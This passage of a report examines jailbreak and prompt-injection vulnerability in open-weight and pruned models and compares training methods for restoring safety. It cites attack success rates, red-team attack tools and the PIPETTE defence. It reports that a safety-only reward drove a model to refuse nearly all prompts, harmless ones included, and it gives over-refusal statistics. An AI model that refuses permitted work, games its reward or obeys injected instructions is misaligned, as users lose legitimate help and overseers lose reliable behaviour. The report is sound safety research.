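Filters alone can greatly change a test result. The Space Lab reports that in Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 5 in a web browser, attacks worked 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and never worked, across 129 scenarios, with them. One safeguard looks for injections in what the model reads, and another checks risky actions before the model takes them. Comparing the protected Claude with an unprotected open-weight model would measure those safeguards along with the training.

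The effect of size is also hard to separate from the other differences between the models. The smallest model Cisco tested, Gemma, had the lowest multi-turn ASR, but it was also the only one from Google. The eight rates are consistent with Gemma being safer because it is small or because of Google's safety training. A company should worry more about Google's larger open-weight models if the reason is size than if it is safety training.

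A developer's name doesn't reliably show which weights a model was built from. Cisco notes that some Nemotron releases use Qwen's weights, while others start from Meta's Llama or from checkpoints that Nvidia trained itself, so an average for "Nvidia models" would mix three sets of parents. The parents can also be vulnerable. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, attackers broke Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the parent of Llama-Nemotron Super, 6.5% of the time, more than any other model. They broke Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the parent of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 5.9% of the time. Similar rates for the pruned models would suggest that they inherited the weakness, and would not be evidence that Puzzle caused it.

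The most useful comparisons are between related models on the same test. Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL started from the same pretrained checkpoint, but only Super VL was distilled from Ultra's pretrained checkpoint. Distillation would be an unlikely cause if both models did badly against the same injections. If only Super VL did badly, the distillation could be the cause, but so could its different post-training or its ability to read images.

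Cisco's leaderboard, which had grown to more than 100 models by August 2026, includes other pruned models alongside chat versions of the larger models they came from. The 14-, 8- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Ministral 3 were all pruned from Mistral Small 3.1, and Meta pruned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B from Llama 3.1 8B. The models in each group come from one developer and are tested with the same attacks. A steady rise in attack success rate (ASR) from the largest Ministral to the smallest would therefore be better evidence about the effect of pruning than any gap between Nvidia's and Google's models. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because Mistral started from a pretrained checkpoint and post-trained each version separately after pruning.

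## Can robustness be restored, and at what cost?

Retraining can restore much of a derived model's resistance to harmful requests, sometimes with only a thousand examples. Some retrained models lose much of their reasoning ability or start refusing harmless requests, while others lose almost nothing.

### Plain refusals and the "safety tax"

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tried this on s1.1-32B, an existing reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen's 32B Instruct model on worked solutions. They paired each of 1,000 harmful requests with a short, fixed chain of thought and a refusal, then trained all of the model's weights on the set for five epochs. They also tried 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset in which a reasoning model thinks at length before giving a safe answer.

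The harm test used 1,000 direct questions and no jailbreaks. The reasoning score is the average of two mathematics tests and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions.

| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent (Qwen 32B Instruct) | 16.7% | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 60.4% | 63.4 |
| Then trained on plain refusals | 0.8% | 32.5 |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3 |

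The parent is a chat model, so the rise in harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% is a before-and-after comparison. Training on plain refusals then removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than its parent. On AIME 2024, the number of problems it solved fell from 12 of 30 to four. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax.

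Safety training reduced reasoning accuracy less in two other 32B reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO. Each lost about 15 points on GPQA, the only reasoning test reported for them, compared with 23 for s1.1. Huang and colleagues treat Qwen's Instruct model as the parent of all three, although R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from a pretrained checkpoint.

SafeChain had a smaller drawback but also improved safety less. It lowered the R1-Distill model's rate of harmful answers from 50.7% to only 42.1%, and didn't lower LIMO's.

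Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and their examples of harmful questions include what the "f word" is in Spanish. Some of the refusals they counted as safe may therefore have been unnecessary. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) later trained other models on the same kind of refusals and tested them on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound alarming. After this training, Qwen3-8B refused 37.6% of these prompts, up from 0.4%, and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6%, up from 5.2%.

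### Teaching a model to reason about safety

A developer can instead train the model on chains of thought that explain why a request is harmful. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of writing these chains. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 known jailbreaks, collected answers from a teacher model, and used a guard model to discard any answer whose reasoning or conclusion was unsafe. They then fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 of the remaining answers and 100 answers to harmless questions.

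They tested the resulting models on 50 other harmful requests, asked directly and with two kinds of attack not used in training. One rewrites the request to be persuasive, and the other has an attacking model revise its prompt after each failure. Each cell in the table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the three conditions, followed by an average score for mathematics and programming.

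| Model | Before | DeepSeek-R1's safe answers | R1's answers with better instructions | Short reasoning from GPT-4o | Plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% / 58.4 | 38.0% / 58.8 | 6.7% / 58.9 | 7.3% / 59.7 | 63.3% / 58.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% / 47.2 | 36.0% / 45.1 | 6.0% / 41.9 | 6.0% / 42.8 | 34.7% / 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% / 80.0 | 58.0% / 79.1 | 6.7% / 76.6 | 12.7% / 77.0 | 1.3% / 66.8 |
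| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% / 73.5 | 31.3% / 73.0 | 3.3% / 73.4 | 1.3% / 75.3 | 26.7% / 54.4 |

Training on R1's ordinary safe answers helped surprisingly little, especially against the attacker that revises its prompts. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to what they call weak vacillation, in which R1 firmly refuses the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking part of the jailbreak, such as whether to play an assigned role. Because these answers were still safe, the guard model did not filter them out, and their share of the data doubled from 33% to 66% as it removed other faulty answers.

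To test this explanation, they trained the 7B model on sets of 250 answers. Removing all the risky patterns except weak vacillation didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the ASR from 45% to 21%. So safe answers can teach a student to comply, as o1-mini's boundary answers may have done in the multilingual distillation experiment.

Filtering out every flawed answer would have left only 6.6% of the data. Zhang and colleagues instead told R1 to assess the risk first, refuse at once if the request was harmful, and ignore any attempt to reframe it. On average across the four models, the attack that revises its prompts succeeded 13% of the time after training on the resulting answers, compared with 63% after training on R1's ordinary answers.

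Short reasoning worked about as well, so a model doesn't seem to need long deliberation to recognise a harmful request. It does seem to need some, since training on plain refusals did not help the 7B model. It also lowered the 32B model's reasoning score by 19 points. The losses affected different subjects in different models. The 32B model's score on one mathematics test fell from 92.2% to 52.2% while its programming score rose slightly, but Qwen3-14B's programming score collapsed while its mathematics score held up. Training a model to refuse without thinking may also stop it from thinking on some kinds of ordinary problem, though this is unconfirmed.

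The 100 harmless examples also reduced over-refusal, which reached 54.7% in the 7B model without them. When they were included, the rate was at most 12% in that model and 14.7% in any of the four, whatever kind of reasoning data the models learned from. These lower rates may somewhat understate the problem, because the harmless training questions and the over-refusal test both came from XSTest.

### Do the studies conflict?

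The two studies mostly agree. Both found that training a 32B model on plain refusals badly damages its reasoning, by 31 points in one study and 19 in the other. They disagree about how much damage safety data that includes reasoning does. SafeChain lowered s1.1's score by 7 points, while Zhang and colleagues' better data caused almost no loss in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The gap is smaller when the model is the same, since SafeChain lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by only 1 point.

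The training settings probably explain part of the rest. Huang and colleagues trained only on harmful requests and used a learning rate of 0.00005. Zhang and colleagues tried several rates on the 7B model and found that 0.000005, a tenth of that, gave the best balance of reasoning and safety, while much higher rates damaged both.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the loss in reasoning performance from training on plain refusals also varies. They trained seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on such refusals using LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. Reasoning scores changed by between −4.7 and +1.9 points. Their models were smaller, so LoRA may not be the only reason for the difference. The main drawback was over-refusal.

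China Unicom's repair, which mixed safety examples with ordinary chains of thought, also did little harm to the R1-Distill models' reasoning. The safety tax is therefore real but largely avoidable, though the Llama 8B student still lost about 5 points when trained on Zhang and colleagues' best safety data.

### Training a model on its own refusals

Training on a teacher model's answers can harm a student model simply because they are very different from what the student would write. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after safety training on answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of about the same size. Their method, ThinkSafe, avoids this by having the student write its own training data.

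The developer puts a sentence before each harmful request telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then reasons about the danger and usually declines. It answers harmless requests as normal. A guard model, Llama Guard 3, discards unsafe answers to either kind of request. The developer then removes the added sentence and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to refuse without being told.

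The argument for this method is that it changes the model as little as possible. Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully 80% of the time, gives an explained refusal 15% of the time and a curt refusal 5% of the time. If the developer deletes the harmful answers and keeps the others in proportion, the target becomes 75% explained refusals and 25% curt ones. In general,

KL(target‖model) = −ln(share of safe answers) + KL(target‖the model's own safe answers).

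For this target the second term is zero, so the total is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. No target without harmful answers can be closer to the model. For a teacher that always refused curtly, the second term would be ln(1/0.25), or 1.39, for a total of 3.00.

The added sentence spoils this slightly, because it can change the mix of refusals as well as their number. Without it, though, the model has too little to learn from. Lee and colleagues tried keeping a request only if five answers generated without the sentence were all safe, and training on the resulting data made Qwen3-8B no safer. A model that answers a request safely half the time passes that test on only 3% of attempts (0.5⁵), so the data mostly covers requests that the model already handles well.

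The table shows ThinkSafe's effect on five of the seven models. The first two columns show the share of harmful answers, and only WildJailbreak includes jailbreaks.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 52.8% → 38.0% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 43.0% → 7.5% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5 → 77.2 |
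| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 38.4% → 7.4% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.3% → 53.0% | 51.6% → 40.5% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.8 → 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 49.7% → 21.2% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7 → 67.6 |

Reasoning and over-refusal barely worsened. But the R1-Distill models remained much less safe than Qwen3 models of similar size, and the 1.5B student improved less on HarmBench than the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe only brings out safety knowledge that a model already has. The R1-Distill students, which have no documented safety stage, may have had less of this knowledge.

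A teacher can then be the better choice. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples in which a larger model reasons from a written policy. Training R1-Distill-Llama-8B on it cut the rate of harmful answers to 21.3% on HarmBench and 17.6% on WildJailbreak, but also lowered reasoning performance by 3 points and raised over-refusal to 12%. A poorly matched teacher can make a model less safe. Training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain raised its share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%.

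One weakness in the evidence for ThinkSafe is that Llama Guard 3 was used both to select the training answers and to identify harmful answers in the tests. If Llama Guard 3 misses some kinds of harmful answers, the model could have learned to produce them without the tests detecting it.

### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but the answers change as the model learns. Its main danger is reward hacking. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) demonstrates this with two rewards for Qwen3-4B. The first gives 1 point if a guard model judges both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The second starts from a helpfulness score and caps it:

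- at −10 if the reasoning or answer is unsafe
- at −5 if the answer is a refusal.

The model scores best on the second reward by giving a safe answer that is still useful, for example by explaining a danger without giving instructions. Alibaba trained only on jailbreaks and harmful requests that produced a mix of safe and unsafe answers across eight samples, since the model would learn nothing from the others. It then tested the model in reasoning mode on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training prompts.

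| | Before | Safety reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, judged by WildGuard | 41.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Unsafe answers, judged by Qwen3-235B | 56.2% | 0.3% | 16.6% |
| Refusals | 6.5% | 95.2% | 6.2% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 55.9% | 53.1% | 51.2% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 65.6% | 66.3% | 63.5% |

With the safety reward alone, the model learned to refuse almost everything. If the 95.2% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least 104 of the 210 harmless ones.

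The combined reward solved that problem, but the resulting model's safety is harder to judge. The model now answers most harmful prompts carefully instead of refusing them, and the two judges disagree about how often those answers are safe. One reason may be that the guard has a third category, "controversial", which the safety-only reward penalizes and the combined reward appears not to. The combined reward also lowered the model's score on science questions by nearly 5 points, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically avoid the safety tax.

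Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COSMO-RL*, mixed safety with general training. They started with supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought from strong teachers, then used reinforcement learning on general reasoning alone. In the last stage they rewarded safety, ethical behaviour and general ability together, because safety learned early can disappear during later training on hard problems. Their reward is a weighted sum:

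reward = w₁ × attention to the image + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task score.

On safety tasks, the task score comes from a reward model that can label an answer safe, unsafe or an unnecessary refusal. The training data also includes jailbreaks made by automatically rewording harmful requests. Ding and colleagues designed the method mainly for models that read images, but they also applied it to R1-Distill-Llama-70B:

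| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 62.0% | 0.2% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 67.1% | 74.2% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 41.9% | 50.5% |

These are among the largest safety gains reported for an R1-Distill model, and over-refusal did not increase. The gains don't establish how well the model resists a determined attacker, because Ding and colleagues don't describe adding jailbreaks to either set of harmful requests for this model.

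The gains in mathematics and programming don't prove that safety training does no harm to capabilities either, because the model received a great deal of general training at the same time. Safety training might have lowered scores by several points while general training raised them by more. Only a second run without the safety rewards would show whether this happened.

Ding and colleagues' main model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also became worse at following instructions, with its score falling from 86.3% to 74.9%. They describe this as no significant drop, although they later acknowledge a tension between safety and following instructions. They don't report this score for the Llama model. For a company whose software depends on replies in an exact format, losing 11 points on following instructions could matter more than losing a point or two on science.

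Reinforcement learning is also slow. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO and with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher was the same model with the refusal instruction added. ThinkSafe took about three hours, GRPO 21 and on-policy distillation 37. The ThinkSafe model was safer than the GRPO model and nearly as safe as the one from on-policy distillation, but it scored almost 2 points lower on reasoning than either.

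### Repairing resistance to prompt injection

None of these repairs teaches an agent to ignore instructions hidden in an email or a web page. To teach this, developers usually run automated attacks on the agent, collect the ones that work, and retrain it on them. Collecting more attacks doesn't always improve the defence, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), which describes a study by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden.

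The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the output of two attack tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. When tested against three new kinds of attack, the copy trained on the larger set fell for them on as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other copy on at most 11. A gap of eight tasks could be chance, but the copy trained on the larger set did worse in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools keep rewording a few tricks, so the thousands of training examples contain few different attacks.

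PIPETTE gives the attack tool a bonus for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who revised their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. The agent completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9% before the training.

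### Two companies' repairs of Nemotron

In an October 2026 announcement carried by Business News This Week, the AI security company Alice reported results for two companies that had post-trained Nemotron models with its help. One of them, AI21, trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL by reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces that Alice had built. The model's resistance to indirect prompt injection rose by 41 points, which Alice says puts it on a par with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

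The 41-point gain is encouraging for a model that attackers compromised 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's tracker. But the announcement gives neither the benchmark nor the starting score, and no technical report turned up. The failure rate could have fallen from 94% to 53%, which would still be poor, or from 65% to 24%.

The second pair of numbers can be compared with results from Alice's own test, which *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) describes. A model fails a scenario if any of three runs is judged insecure. Nemotron 3 Ultra failed 65% of the scenarios, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed 24%. If AI21 used this test and started near Ultra's score, its model would now match Opus 4.8, but this is a guess.

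Alice says it built the simulated workplaces both to train and to test the agent. If the test attacks came from the same source as the training attacks, the agent may have learned to resist Alice's attacks more than prompt injection in general, which is the weakness the PIPETTE researchers describe. Outsiders can't check this without the data. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) likewise criticises OpenAI's and Google's defences against prompt injection because their code and data are private.

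Inflection, which makes the chatbot Pi, addressed a different problem by fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super to flatter users less and avoid encouraging unhealthy attachment. Alice produced long training conversations using more than 20 personas, some vulnerable and others manipulative. Pi's "alignment score" rose by 30%, with unnecessary refusals at 1.6%. Nobody can compare this result with the others without knowing what the score measures and whether 30% means percentage points. The work is interesting mainly because the training used whole conversations, where these harms develop gradually.

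### What have the repairs been tested against?

A repair is only useful if it works on attacks the developer didn't train on, holds up in conversation, leaves harmless requests alone and survives later training. The published tests cover these unevenly:

| Repair | Attacks in the test | Several turns | Over-refusal | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals (Huang and colleagues) | None, only direct requests | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
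| Reasoning about safety (Zhang and colleagues) | Two kinds not used in training | Not reported | Up to 14.7% with harmless examples | Not reported |
| ThinkSafe | Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak | No | At most 6.4% | Not reported |
| Combined reward (Qwen3Guard) | Same collection as the training prompts | Not reported | No separate figure | Not reported |
| COSMO-RL, Llama 70B | None described | Not reported | 2% | Not reported |
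| PIPETTE | New attacks, some of them adaptive | Not reported | Slightly more ordinary tasks completed | Not reported |
| AI21 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No figure | Not disclosed |
| Inflection | Not disclosed | Used in training | 1.6% | Not disclosed |

The lack of multi-turn tests is serious because Cisco found that attacks spread over a conversation succeeded about five times as often as single-message attacks.

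The last column matters most for open-weight models, since many customers fine-tune them again. In earlier experiments, even models that had learned explained refusals gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests after further training on harmless instructions. ThinkSafe's refusals might last longer, because they are close to what the model would write anyway. On Qwen3-1.7B, its training data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1. Models in the earlier experiments tended to forget text with lower perplexity more slowly, though the link was weak.

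Lee and colleagues have published their repaired models, so anyone could fine-tune one on ordinary instructions and repeat the safety tests. Until somebody does, a company that adapts a repaired model should mix safety examples into its own training data and retest the model's refusals afterwards.
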